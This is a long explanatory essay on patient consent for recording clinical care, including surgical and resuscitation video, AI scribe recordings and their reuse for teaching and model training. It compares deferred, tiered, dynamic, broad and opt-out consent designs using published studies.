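A camera inside the abdomen records no face or voice, and the hospital can usually explain the recording before a planned operation. This is why the GMC treats consent to keyhole surgery as covering the images, and lets doctors use them for teaching once they are anonymised. A wall camera in the operating room films the patient's body and the staff, so its footage needs the same care as other recordings.

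Surgeons sometimes want to film an unexpected complication because it would be useful for teaching. The GMC allows this if the patient can agree at the time, but a patient under general anaesthetic cannot. A surgeon who may want to record more than internal images should therefore ask the patient before the operation.

Ethics boards oversee the use of surgical video in research, but oversight of its use in teaching and quality improvement varies between hospitals, as the medical ethicist Julie Aultman explains in Relias Media's *Many Ethical Considerations if Surgeons Record Procedures*. She recommends a committee in each hospital, and wants faces blurred or kept out of the frame unless the patient or a representative consents. A team that included the Dublin surgeon Ronan Cahill found only 25 publications on the ethics of recording operations, most of them Western and focused on the benefits.

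### Filming when nobody can be asked

A 2018 review of newborn resuscitation by den Boer and colleagues, reprinted in den Boer's thesis, explains why one video can need several kinds of permission. Patient care, quality assurance, research and education each have their own rules on consent, privacy and storage.

| Use of the same video | Do hospitals need the parents' consent? | How long the video lasts |
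|---|---|---|
| Quality assurance | Hospitals often consider it unnecessary | Several centres delete it straight after review |
| Patient care, as part of the medical record | Hospitals may not ask if filming is standard care | Up to 30 years |
| Research | Yes, with possible exceptions for studies of existing records or de-identified footage | Often 15 years |
| Education | Hospitals should consider it, to protect the family's privacy | No usual period |

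Leiden's programme began filming in 2009 for research, then added audits and teaching, and in 2016 made the videos part of the medical record. The last step helps parents, who can watch the video and ask for a copy. But more staff can open a medical record than a research file, and the hospital has to keep the record much longer.

Newborn units have one advantage over trauma teams, because most parents can hear about filming before the birth. The units still differ in how they ask:

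- For the recordings in *Midwives' Evaluation of a Neonatal Resuscitation in High- and Low-Resource Settings*, parents agreed before delivery to both filming and scientific use.
- The two Norwegian hospitals and Leiden film unless parents opt out. In Norway, the researchers also deleted every video within a week of reviewing it.
- In the Ugandan and Vietnamese studies described in *Neonatal resuscitation monitoring*, staff deleted the video if parents did not consent. The camera showed only the baby and the resuscitator's hands, and the sound was off.

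The narrow picture and missing sound protect parents and staff, but they also keep a team from reviewing how its members talked to each other.

In *trauma video review*, staff watch recordings of a team treating severely injured patients. The patient may have arrived unconscious and alone, so hospitals can rarely ask for consent beforehand. In the United States, HIPAA lets them treat such reviews as quality work without the patient's authorization. But Den Boer reports that many trauma centres have chosen not to film resuscitations because they fear lawsuits, although the newborn units in the 2018 review reported no lawsuits. Research at one trauma centre, cited by De Masi and colleagues, found that filming affected decisions, made staff hold back their emotions and changed how they were held to account. A trauma centre that wants honest debriefings therefore needs its staff's support, and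 must also decide what to ask patients.

### Asking afterwards

Under *deferred consent*, which was developed for emergency research, researchers enrol a patient without asking, then ask as soon as they reasonably can for permission to continue and to use the data they already have. Leiden's newborn unit first did this in 2008. If researchers always waited for consent, they would miss the babies born most urgently, who are also at the highest risk, and the results might not apply to those babies. Asking every expectant mother in advance would burden many families whose babies never need the treatment.

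The name is slightly misleading because nobody can consent to something that has already happened. Parents can only decide what happens to the recording next, and they may feel unable to refuse a request from the team that has just saved their child.

De Masi and colleagues cite a review which found that people accept deferred consent most readily for low-risk interventions that have to happen quickly. They doubt that continuous filming of identifiable people fits this description. Deferred consent suits filming better than drug trials in one respect, because a hospital can delete a video that nobody has watched but cannot take back a drug. However, there is less reason to film before asking, because the video mainly benefits staff and later patients, while a trial drug may help the patient who receives it.

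The AMA accepts deferred consent for teaching. A doctor who could not get consent before recording must get it before using the recording to educate anyone. The AMA also says that doctors should record patients who cannot decide for themselves only in rare circumstances, and with the consent of a parent, guardian or other authorised person. A hospital that records a child who arrives by ambulance without her parents probably cannot follow both rules.

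### The 48-hour proposal

De Masi and colleagues propose a fuller version of deferred consent for children's emergencies:

1. The hospital starts recording on its own authority.
2. Within 48 hours, a digital system contacts the family and explains each possible use, such as debriefing, staff training and algorithm development.
3. The family allows or refuses each use separately, and can change its mind later.
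4. Until the family answers, the most restrictive setting applies.

Clinicians would also have choices about their own recordings. Nobody has tested the whole scheme, and De Masi and colleagues present it as a direction for hospitals to move in, not as a condition for using cameras. They also admit that hospital computer systems often lack a common way to track where data came from. Even if software for recording these permissions worked perfectly, the proposal would run into other difficulties.

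Forty-eight hours may be far too soon for bereaved families. In *Reviewing recordings of neonatal resuscitation with parents* (den Boer, Houtlosser and colleagues, 2021), parents of very premature babies watched the video of their child's resuscitation with a clinician, typically about a month after the birth. They considered timing the most important condition for a good experience and wanted to wait until the baby was stable. Parents whose baby had died usually watched at a follow-up meeting. On seven of 27 occasions, staff thought the parents were too distressed to be invited to take part in the study.

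Parents could be very hurt to receive a message two days after their child's death that includes an option to let the recording be used for algorithm development. The hospital could instead tell them that a recording exists and who can see it, and wait to ask about other uses until they meet the doctor again.

Even the most restrictive setting should keep the recording. On 13 of the 20 occasions the researchers observed, parents asked for a copy or for still pictures, and a father who had lost two children valued any keepsake of them. Only two bereaved parents gave interviews, so the study cannot show what most bereaved parents want. But deletion is irreversible, and a hospital that keeps a video can still delete it later if the parents ask.

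Asking every family about later uses of a recording would add to staff workload. The two Norwegian hospitals filmed 440 resuscitations in a year but held only 52 debriefings, and one of them did not have enough staff to score its videos. A digital system could send the messages automatically, but staff would still have to answer parents' questions, find interpreters and notice when a message was about to reach a grieving family. Most families would be making choices about a recording that nobody planned to use. A hospital could reduce the work by telling every family that a recording exists, and asking about teaching or algorithm development only when somebody wants to use that recording for one of those purposes.

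If a team reviews a video on the first day and the family refuses debriefing on the second, the hospital can delete the file, but staff will remember what they saw. De Masi and colleagues are not quite consistent about whether the team should wait for the family's answer. They include debriefing among the uses a family could refuse, so the team would have to wait, but elsewhere they want team review to be the default. A two-day delay would matter little in a programme like the Norwegian one, where debriefings were monthly by the end, but waiting a month for a distressed family to reply would matter more.

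It would be simpler to let the team that gave the care watch the recording without permission, and to tell the family so. A form should not offer parents a choice that the hospital has already made. Leiden's staff-wide audits go further and would need a separate decision. Philadelphia's live stream cannot fit the scheme, because colleagues see the resuscitation before anyone could ask the family.

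### Should the camera be off?

Misrai and colleagues take the opposite view on emergencies and want recording to be off by default where valid consent is impracticable. They say so briefly, in an article about AI scribes in consultations that does not discuss video review of resuscitations.

The rule is sensible for a scribe, because if the software stays off, the clinician writes or dictates the note as before and the patient loses little. Switching off a resuscitation camera is a greater loss, because the written record is often wrong and the event cannot be filmed later. But it also means there is no recording to leak, reach a court or end up in a dataset.

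Whether to film before asking the family should depend on whether the hospital can enforce its own restrictions. If it can limit a recording to the treating team and reliably delete it when the family asks, the family loses little by being asked afterwards. If staff can copy the file to a shared drive, or the vendor receives it immediately, the hospital cannot enforce the restriction and the camera should stay off. A hospital with no debriefing programme also has no good reason to film before asking.

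In the UK, the purpose of a recording also matters when an adult cannot consent. If treatment must begin immediately, the GMC permits a recording that is an integral part of it. A recording made for teaching must be necessary and must benefit the patient or be in her best interests, and recordings made for seminars rarely meet that test. Doctors can use a video already made for her care in teaching if they anonymise it. If they cannot, they should seek agreement from someone with legal power to decide for her. If nobody has that power, the doctor may decide to use the video, but only on public interest grounds.

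### When the child grows up

De Masi and colleagues imagine a three-year-old whose resuscitation is filmed. At eighteen, she discovers that the footage has been used to train commercial AI systems. Her parents may have agreed, but she never had a chance to object.

The GMC's rule letting a maturing child change a parent's consent helps only if a doctor sees the child again, and a healthy teenager may never return to the hospital that saved her. To reach her and carry out any change to the consent, the hospital would need her current address and a record of everyone who received the footage. De Masi and colleagues want the committees that govern such recordings to include parents, experts in children's ethics and, where appropriate, young people. They also want retention rules to take lifelong effects into account.

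Deleting the recording early would prevent the unwelcome discovery, but some children may want to see it. In Leiden, parents expected the video to help them answer their child's questions about the start of her life. One couple who had lost two of their triplets wanted to show the surviving daughter her brother and sister. The hospital can give parents a copy for this purpose without keeping the video for teachers or engineers.

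Training AI models on a child's recording deserves the strictest rule because the child cannot undo it later. A hospital could withhold recordings that identify a child from AI training until she is old enough to decide. Developers would then have fewer recordings of children, so their software might work less well in children's emergencies, which could harm other sick children. In the meantime, parents could still allow uses that can be reversed, such as showing a clip to trainees for a few months.

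## Can permission be asked for each use separately, and should it be?

Hospitals can ask patients about each use of a recording separately, and many patients given that choice accept some uses and refuse others. Applying their answers to every transcript, clip and dataset made from the recording is much harder, and withdrawing consent does not affect copies that have left the hospital's systems. Asking can also leave a hospital with an unrepresentative set of recordings, because the patients who agree differ from those who never reply. For some uses, a clear notice, an easy way to object and an independent committee protect patients better than another consent request.

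### Four ways to ask

With an *all-or-nothing* form, a patient agrees to everything listed or to nothing. *Broad consent* is one agreement to a wide class of future uses that nobody can specify yet. The review *Participant Contributions to Person-Generated Health Data Research Using Mobile Devices* distinguishes broad consent from *blanket consent*, which sets no restrictions. *Tiered consent* lets patients accept some uses and refuse others. *Dynamic consent* adds a continuing digital channel where patients can review and change their choices.

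| Design | What the patient decides | What a new use requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | Yes or no to the whole list | A new request | One objection blocks every use, or the patient gives in |
| Broad | Yes or no to a class of uses | Nothing, if the use falls within the class | She cannot know what she is agreeing to in detail |
| Tiered | Yes or no to each use | A new request, unless one of the tiers covers it | Staff have to keep track of many combinations |
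| Dynamic | Yes or no to each use, with later changes | A message asking about it | It depends on people reading messages and logging in |

Hospitals can combine these designs. For example, a patient could give broad consent to university research but choose to be asked separately about each commercial project. The review calls this *meta consent*.

American surgical consent forms rarely let patients choose which uses of a recording to allow. Habib, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Patient rights and consent form language about intraoperative audiovisual recording*, collected general consent forms from 104 US hospitals that perform many operations. Seventy forms mentioned recording, and 66 of those gave a purpose, most often education. Only two let the patient refuse a particular use, three mentioned withdrawing consent and five mentioned asking again before a new use. The typical passage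 on recording was about 36 words long and written at a third-year college reading level. Some hospitals may have separate recording forms that the researchers did not see. At hospitals without one, a patient who wants the operation but not the teaching video may have to cross out a line on the general form and rely on staff to notice.

### What people choose when they have a choice

In a trial at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston, reported in *To share or not to share* (2011), McGuire and colleagues randomly assigned 323 adults joining one of six genome studies to one of three consent forms. The traditional form gave no separate choice about sharing genetic data, the binary form let people accept or refuse public release, and the tiered form added the option of a database with controlled access. At a later visit, researchers went through all three forms with every participant and let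 them change their decisions.

Before that visit, 83.9% had agreed to public release. Afterwards, 53.1% chose public release, 33.1% chose controlled access and 13.7% did not want to share at all. So 86.2% still shared their data, and the main change was who could see it. Only one person declined to join a genome study because of concerns about data sharing. Many who preferred controlled access had apparently accepted public release when their form offered no middle option. The detailed explanation at the later visit may also have changed some minds, as the longer explanation of the scribe did in New York.

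*Research participants’ perceptions and views on consent for biobank research* summarises earlier focus groups with 15 people, in which McGuire and colleagues found that participants wanted several options but were more likely to agree to public release when they had fewer. An organisation that wants as much data as possible therefore has a reason to offer few options. *Open Access Data Sharing in Genomic Research* reports that Hispanic, unmarried and more educated participants in the trial were less likely to choose public release, as were parents deciding for a child. Most participants were quite ill and trusted their doctors, so healthier patients might be more cautious.

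Kim, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Patient Perspectives About Decisions to Share Medical Data and Biospecimens for Research*, tested tiered permission with real medical records. At two academic medical centres in Southern California, 1,246 patients chose which parts of their records researchers could use and which kinds of institution could receive them. The hospitals honoured these choices during the study and sent patients regular reports on the research that had used their records.

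Only 3.7% of patients refused to share anything, 23.4% shared everything with every kind of researcher, and the other 72.9% were selective. Almost half (47.4%) refused to share with for-profit institutions, compared with 28.3% for nonprofits and 3.7% for the patient's own hospital. If a single yes-or-no question had covered all three kinds of institution, most of the selective patients would have had to either drop their objection or refuse uses they were happy to allow.

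Patients also shared more when the boxes started out ticked and they had to untick what they did not want to share than when they had to tick the boxes themselves. This was true for all 59 items. It made little difference whether the form listed all 59 items or only 18 categories. A hospital could therefore ask about a few broad uses without distorting the answers much, but pre-ticked boxes would produce more agreement than patients would give unprompted.

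Part of what people want from repeated requests may be information. *A Survey of U.S Adults’ Opinions* describes an experiment in which 2,601 people read about a national study of genes and environment. When the researchers described only the consent model, 64% said they would share their information under broad consent, compared with 72% if the study asked each time, 75% with a menu of choices and 73% with dynamic consent. The difference between the models almost disappeared when other respondents were also told that a website would show which studies were using their information and what each had learned. The study was hypothetical, but a public list of uses costs a hospital much less than a message to every patient.

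### Ten years of dynamic consent

Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues (2022), in *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study*, describe a health study of 13,393 adults in a rural valley in northern Italy. Participants answer consent questions on a screen at the study centre. They have to accept some items, such as giving blood, to join. They can decide on others, such as data sharing and what happens to their samples if they die, and can change those answers later online or by telephone.

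Almost everyone (99.7%) allowed sharing of coded data with research partners. From 2011 to 2018, 22 people, or about one in 600, changed any of their choices. The rest could have been content, or could have forgotten they could change anything. The team reports that participants valued the option in a 2014 survey, though older people found the online system harder to use. Critics of dynamic consent worry about *consent fatigue*, where people get so many requests that they stop reading them. Mascalzoni and colleagues say the study avoided this because participants chose how it contacted them, and a governing body worked within rules agreed at the start.

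Some of this would transfer to clinics. A short film replaced the staff's spoken explanation, cutting the time from about 20 minutes to five and leaving participants with fewer questions. Half of the changes of mind came within 18 days of the original consent. If patients behave similarly, making vendors wait a few weeks before model training would catch many withdrawals in time. However, these participants had volunteered for research and visited a centre with staff to help them, so they had more reason to log in than a patient who agreed to a scribe in ten seconds.

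### Tests on clinical recordings

*The 'One in a Million' study* (Jepson, Salisbury and colleagues, 2017) comes closest to testing tiered consent on recorded consultations. The researchers built an archive of visits to 23 family doctors in the west of England. Patients got a leaflet on arrival and could talk to a researcher before deciding. They could choose video or sound alone, and separately allow use by the research team, by other researchers and in teaching materials.

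In the study by Jepson and colleagues, 334 of 421 eligible patients (79.3%) took part. Of those, 89.8% allowed use by other researchers and 89.5% allowed use in teaching materials. So patients in an ordinary waiting room can answer separate questions about one recording, and most say yes when a university is asking. The study did not offer an option for commercial use, and it excluded the people who are hardest to ask: children, people who could not give consent and people who did not speak fluent English.

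In a smaller British study, *Physician Associate and General Practitioner Consultations*, 73 of 86 patients agreed to filming. One later withdrew, and another allowed only one of the two cameras, so the researchers deleted the recording from the other camera. A research team can easily honour such requests when it holds all the files itself.

Patients awaiting surgery are even more willing to agree, at least on a questionnaire. Risch, Hügelmann and colleagues (2026), in *The OR black box in urology*, surveyed patients at a German university hospital, and 304 of 316 (96.2%) agreed to storage of a video of their operation. Agreement varied by use, from 96.3% for medical documentation to 80.3% for patient education. Surgeons handed out the questionnaires, although the answers were anonymous. Risch and colleagues also cite a British survey in which 77.9% would share health data with the NHS but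 only 26.4% with commercial companies, so high acceptance of use inside the hospital is weak evidence that patients would accept use by a vendor.

### Calculation: how many patients accept every use?

If a form lists four uses and 80% of patients would accept each one, the share who accept all four depends on how much the refusals overlap.

- If the same 20% of patients refuse every use, 80% accept all four.
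- If a patient's answer about one use tells us nothing about her answers to the others, 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41, so 41% accept all four.
- If no patient refuses more than one use, 4 × 20% = 80% refuse something, and only 20% accept all four.

With a tiered form, the hospital could use 80% of recordings for each purpose in all three cases. With an all-or-nothing form, it could use only 41% if patients' answers were independent, even though just one patient in 625 (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) would object to all four uses.

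Real answers probably overlap, because somebody who distrusts the hospital is likely to refuse several uses. The figure would then lie between 41% and 80%. In the English archive, at least 79.3% of participants must have accepted both outside researchers and teaching (89.8 + 89.5 − 100), so an all-or-nothing form would have lost little. It would have lost much more in California, where only 23.4% were willing to share everything with everyone.

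This assumes that patients refuse an all-or-nothing form when they object to any part of it, but many sign anyway. At Baylor, almost nobody gave up a place in a genome study over data sharing, though nearly half did not want their data released publicly once they had seen the alternatives. A hospital with an all-or-nothing form therefore either loses recordings or collects signatures from people who object to part of what they signed. Patients are more likely to sign despite their objections when they think their operation or their doctor's goodwill depends on it.

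### Making permission follow the recording

A tiered consent form is inexpensive to build. *An e-consent framework for tiered informed consent for human genomic research* (Tamuhla, Tiffin and Allie, 2022) provides a reusable template for REDCap, a common program for managing research data. *Obtaining informed consent for genomics research in Africa* reports that five of 13 genomics projects in a pan-African programme used tiered consent, seven used broad consent and one asked for consent to a specific study. *Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues* reports critics' objections that tiered consent is hard to run and makes data less useful. Most of the difficulty comes when the hospital's software has to apply the patient's answers.

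Software can check permission for each use only if the permission is in a form it can read. HL7 FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health records, includes a Consent record for this purpose. The record identifies the patient and holds rules that permit or deny access to particular data, for particular people, purposes and periods. A hospital can start with a rule that denies everything and add exceptions. Purposes such as treatment, quality improvement or research are represented by codes, so a program can compare the purpose of a request with those the patient has allowed.

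The Data Use Ontology, from the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, does a similar job for research datasets. Its standard labels include "general research use" and research on a named disease only. Others add conditions, such as non-commercial use only or approval by an ethics committee. One label rules out research to develop methods such as software and algorithms, which comes close to ruling out model training. The ontology was designed for sharing genomic data with researchers, so it has no labels for debriefing or for playing a clip to trainees. A hospital could use FHIR for its own recordings and the ontology's labels for datasets it gives to researchers. It would need separate codes for teaching staff and training models, because the word "training" would otherwise be as ambiguous in the software as it is on paper forms.

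*Health disparities and selection bias in obtaining broad consent* (Brütting, Moser and colleagues, 2025) describes a research database to which family practices in Germany already send patient records. Patients sign a broad consent form on a tablet, and software sends it in FHIR format to a trusted third party, which manages the consents and replaces names with codes. But someone at the practice has to enter the consent, or its withdrawal, into the patient's record by hand, and a withdrawal could easily get lost at that point.

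### One recording through the system

Suppose a man sees his family doctor about migraines, and a scribe records the visit. Afterwards he answers four questions on a tablet. He allows accuracy checks, teaching and the vendor's model training, but refuses to let managers use the recording to assess his doctor.

1. The practice's system saves his answers as a consent record and links the audio to it.
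2. The scribe makes a transcript, which gets a link to the same consent record. In April, a teacher cuts out a two-minute clip and the clip gets the link too.
3. When somebody tries to open one of these files, the software compares that person's role and stated purpose with the consent record. A teacher can play the clip to trainees. A manager who requests the transcript for an appraisal gets a refusal, and the system logs the attempt.
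4. In May, the vendor builds a dataset from 2,000 transcripts, each with its own link. A use is allowed for the whole dataset only if all 2,000 patients allow it. If one patient has refused model training, the software has to leave out her transcript or block the dataset.
5. On 10 June, the man withdraws his permission for teaching and model training. The practice updates one consent record, and the new answers apply to every file linked to it.

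The withdrawal works because the files share one up-to-date record. If the software had copied his March answers onto the clip, the clip would still be marked as permitted for teaching.

| Where his words are on 10 June | Effect of the withdrawal |
|---|---|
| Transcript and clip on the practice's server | The software blocks teaching at once; accuracy checks can continue |
| Clip on a teacher's laptop | None, until somebody finds the copy and deletes it |
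| Vendor's dataset, if the transcript still has its link | The vendor can remove the transcript before the next round of model training |
| Vendor's dataset, if the vendor has destroyed the links | Nobody can reliably find his transcript |
| The practice's published accuracy figure | The figure stands |
| A model the vendor has already trained | The model keeps what it learned; the vendor can leave him out of the next version |

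A copy left on a laptop is the most common failure and the easiest to prevent. If teachers can only stream clips, they have no file to forget, although someone can still film the screen. The same problem arises whenever a hospital sends recordings to an outside organisation that does not use its system. Gerardi and colleagues propose software that asks patients each time one research project wants to pass their data to another, so that permission moves with the data. This would work only if every recipient took part.

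Correcting published statistics after a patient withdraws could do more harm than leaving them alone. Suppose a hospital reported that 46 of 200 notes contained an error. If it removed the patient's note and published a new figure of 45 out of 199, anybody who knew about the withdrawal could work out that the note contained an error. Hospitals should therefore leave published totals unchanged and tell patients beforehand that withdrawing will not change these totals.

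The effect of one patient's data cannot be reliably removed from a trained model, so his permission for model training should count as final once training starts, and the tablet should have displayed this to him. The software also cannot detect when someone gives a false reason for a request. A manager could request the transcript for an "accuracy check" and then use it in the appraisal. Logs make this easier to discover but do not prevent it. Many hospitals still cannot carry out the five steps because of the gaps in data tracking that De Masi and colleagues acknowledge.

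### Who is missing when everyone has to agree

Even a perfect system for asking permission would face the objection that consent is the wrong safeguard. Asking takes time that clinicians do not have, as the Toronto doctors found with a single question about the scribe. Patient advocates want clinics to ask more. In EPIC's *Does AI belong in the exam room?* (2026), Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at this privacy organisation (unrelated to the records company Epic), says clinics should ask for consent separately from the usual paperwork and repeat the request, adding that "once every 10 years is not enough." Repeated requests protect patients who read them, but many patients asked four questions at every visit would soon tap "yes" without reading.

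A more serious problem for some uses is *consent bias*, which arises when people who agree differ from those who do not. Kho, Duffett and colleagues (2009), in *Written informed consent and selection bias in observational studies using medical records*, reviewed 17 studies that had asked for permission to use medical records. Of 161,604 eligible patients, 66.9% agreed, and the rate ranged from 36.6% to 92.9% across studies. Those who agreed often differed from the rest in age, sex, race, income, education or health, but in no consistent direction. They were sicker in some studies and healthier in others, so researchers cannot correct for the bias with a standard adjustment.

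The Canadian Stroke Registry spent a quarter of its budget on seeking consent but reached only 50.6% participation, according to *Ethical issues in implementation research*. The patients who agreed differed so much from the others that the investigators stopped their follow-up surveys and record-linkage studies.

Newer studies find the same problem. Bosmani, Carboni and colleagues (2023), in *REPRESENT*, report that Geneva's university hospitals wrote to 44,819 former inpatients asking to use their data for research. Only 23% signed, 6% refused and 64% never replied. A hospital that requires a signature has to treat silence as refusal. People with dementia or drug problems were less likely to sign. At the German practice, 76.1% of the 439 patients who gave broad consent had a chronic condition, compared with 51.6% of the other patients. This may be because staff mostly asked people who came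 in often, but the practice did not record whom they approached.

Hospitals that try to learn from routine care face this too. *Asking informed consent may lead to significant participation bias* describes a programme in Utrecht that aimed to measure heart risk factors in every new patient with a suspected vascular problem. Of 5,730 patients invited, 2,378 agreed. Refusal was associated with lower education, among other factors.

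For a scribe, language is probably the most important difference. In Geneva, 29% of French speakers signed the consent form, compared with 21% of other patients who had a translation in their language and 15% of those who did not. An accuracy check limited to patients who signed would therefore include too few of the people whose speech the software is most likely to get wrong.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a scribe makes a serious error in 4% of visits with French speakers and 12% of visits with others. With Geneva's mix of patients, the true error rate would be about 6.4%, but the rate among patients who signed would be about 5.8%. By auditing only those patients, the hospital would underestimate the problem by roughly a tenth, which is tolerable for an overall figure. The underestimate would be worse if patients refused because the visit had gone badly, since the audit would then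 miss the consultations it is meant to find.

The argument from bias is therefore strong for quality measurement, because the hospital needs to know about everybody. It hardly matters for teaching, because a lecturer needs one good example, not a representative sample. A vendor does need varied voices to build a good model, but it can recruit and pay volunteers from the groups it lacks. Kho and colleagues recommend that researchers ask ethics boards to waive consent for low-risk studies of records, and otherwise collect basic facts about everyone eligible so they can measure the bias. That seems right for an accuracy audit, but it doesn't seem to justify training a commercial model on recordings of patients who never agreed.

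### Do patients have a duty to contribute?

In 2013 the bioethicist Ruth Faden and colleagues set out an ethical framework for a *learning health system*, one that routinely studies its own care to improve it. Most of its obligations fall on clinicians and institutions, such as giving each patient the best care, avoiding needless burdens and reducing health inequalities. It also obliges patients to contribute to improving care. Patients benefit from what hospitals learned from earlier patients, so it is fair to expect them to help later ones in the same way when the risk is low. On this view, a hospital that asks permission to check its scribe's accuracy is asking for a favour when patients already share the responsibility for improving care.

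*Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society* makes a similar argument from the *duty of easy rescue*, the principle that people should help others when the benefit is great and the burden on themselves is small. It also points out that organisations sometimes use long consent forms to protect themselves from liability rather than to inform people.

This argument is partly right. A patient who wants her own note to be accurate, but won't let anyone use her recording to check how often notes are wrong, is relying on other patients to allow it. But even if patients have a duty to share their recordings, that doesn't entitle others to use them without permission. Most people think they should give to charity, but would still object if a charity took their money without asking. The argument supports asking patients to share their recordings more strongly than it supports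 reusing them without telling patients.

The duty also depends on who benefits. Patients of a public hospital benefit from what it learns about sepsis or misdiagnosis. When a vendor trains a model, its shareholders and customers gain first, and patients may or may not get a better scribe later. In California, patients were far more willing to share with their own hospital than with companies. Their reluctance to share with companies is reasonable if the duty rests on everyone getting something back. A hospital could strengthen its case by negotiating a return, such as lower prices or free access to the model for public clinics, but it would have to explain the deal to patients.

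Trust also matters because a learning system needs patients to keep coming. If patients discover from a lawsuit or a newspaper that their consultations trained a product, some will refuse all recording, including for uses they would have accepted. *Let's get the best quality research we can*, a set of focus groups on using existing health records, suggests that people care about being told. All the participants said they would agree to research on their records if asked, but they split evenly over use without asking. Some thought the public benefit was enough, and others thought it was good manners to ask. After the researchers explained consent bias, participants sympathised with the difficulty.

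The reply most relevant to recordings is that patients may leave things out. The duty of easy rescue assumes that contributing data is a small burden. That is often true of a blood result, which is the same whether or not researchers will see it. A conversation can change when people know that others will use it, as some of the doctors interviewed by Huang and colleagues suspected, and a patient who holds something back may get worse care. On sensitive subjects, a right to refuse protects the quality of the data as well as the patient.

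### Notice, opt-out and independent oversight

A hospital can take a middle course between asking everyone and asking nobody by telling patients about a use and leaving out those who object. The best evidence on how this works is a Dutch trial by Rebers, Vermeulen and colleagues, *A Randomised Controlled Trial of Consent Procedures* (2016). Six hospitals had tissue left over from 1,319 patients' operations and tests, and wanted to keep it for research. The researchers randomly assigned patients to three procedures: signed consent; "opt-out plus", an opt-out with a spoken explanation and a leaflet; and the usual opt-out, with little or no explanation.

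| | Signed consent | Opt-out plus | Usual opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue available for research | 60.7% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Patients who felt well informed | 71% | 69% | 31% |
| Patients who knew the hospital might store tissue | 71% | 71% | 30% |
| Staff satisfied with the procedure | 48% | 90% | 69% |
| Average time to inform patients | 3.0 minutes | 1.7 minutes | Not measured |

One patient refused in the signed-consent group and one objected under opt-out plus. The difference between the groups came from 172 people who never returned the consent form. The opt-out plus procedure kept patients as well informed as signed consent did, took less time and led to almost no loss of tissue.

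The 99.8% may not all have agreed, because under opt-out plus almost three in ten did not know that the hospital might store their tissue, and people cannot object to a use they don't know about. Patients' preferences also differed between the questionnaire, where 53% preferred signed consent and 31% opt-out plus, and the interviews, where opt-out plus was the most popular choice. People tended to prefer the procedure they had been through.

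Recorded conversations are also more revealing than stored tissue, at least to a listener. Opt-out plus seems reasonable for uses that stay close to the patient's care, where nobody outside the hospital gets the recording and no decision about an individual follows. Accuracy checks and debriefing by the treating team meet these conditions. Teaching with an identifiable clip does not, so the hospital should ask first. Model training for a vendor needs a separate question, and no reply should count as "no", because the patient cannot undo the training and many people object to commercial use. Similarly, three of the publications reviewed in *Ethical perspectives on surgical video recording for patients, surgeons and society* recommend that hospitals discuss the possible uses of a surgical video, particularly commercial ones, when they ask for consent.

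An opt-out should also distinguish between uses. The single opt-out in the European Health Data Space is an all-or-nothing form in reverse.

Oversight is still needed when patients are notified, because few of them can judge a vendor's contract or a de-identification report. A committee can judge these documents and consider everyone's interests, whereas each patient decides only for herself. Outside researchers who want to use the English consultation archive need approval from an NHS ethics committee and from the university's data access committee, even though patients have already consented. Bosmani and colleagues suggest combining an opt-out with stricter ethical and legal supervision and regularly informing patients about studies.

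To apply this to recordings, a hospital would need a committee that can refuse projects and that includes patients and people from outside the hospital. The committee should list every use it approves on a public website, like the one that made Americans as willing to accept broad consent as any other kind. A committee of the hospital's managers and lawyers that couldn't refuse projects and didn't publish its approvals would give patients little protection, and the hospital might still use the committee's approval as a reason not to ask anyone's permission.

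### Broad consent under the US Common Rule

Since January 2019 the revised Common Rule has let researchers ask for broad consent to store identifiable information and reuse it in later studies. The consent form must describe the possible kinds of research, the information involved, the kinds of institution that may receive it and how long they may keep and use it. It must also warn people that they may not be told about particular studies. An ethics board then gives later projects a limited review instead of a full one.

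This would suit a research archive of consultations like the English one, but it would do little for most other reuse of hospital recordings, which does not count as research. The rule also does not cover information that researchers cannot link to a person, so a vendor that works with de-identified transcripts can avoid it.

The rule also protects patients who refuse broad consent, because an ethics board cannot later waive consent for research that uses their identifiable information. The board can still waive consent for patients who were never asked. A hospital that asks therefore has to record every refusal and keep those patients' recordings out of later studies, while a hospital that asks nobody can apply for a waiver covering all its patients. Regulators could remove the advantage of not asking by letting patients register a refusal without waiting for a hospital to ask, and requiring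 ethics boards to respect it.
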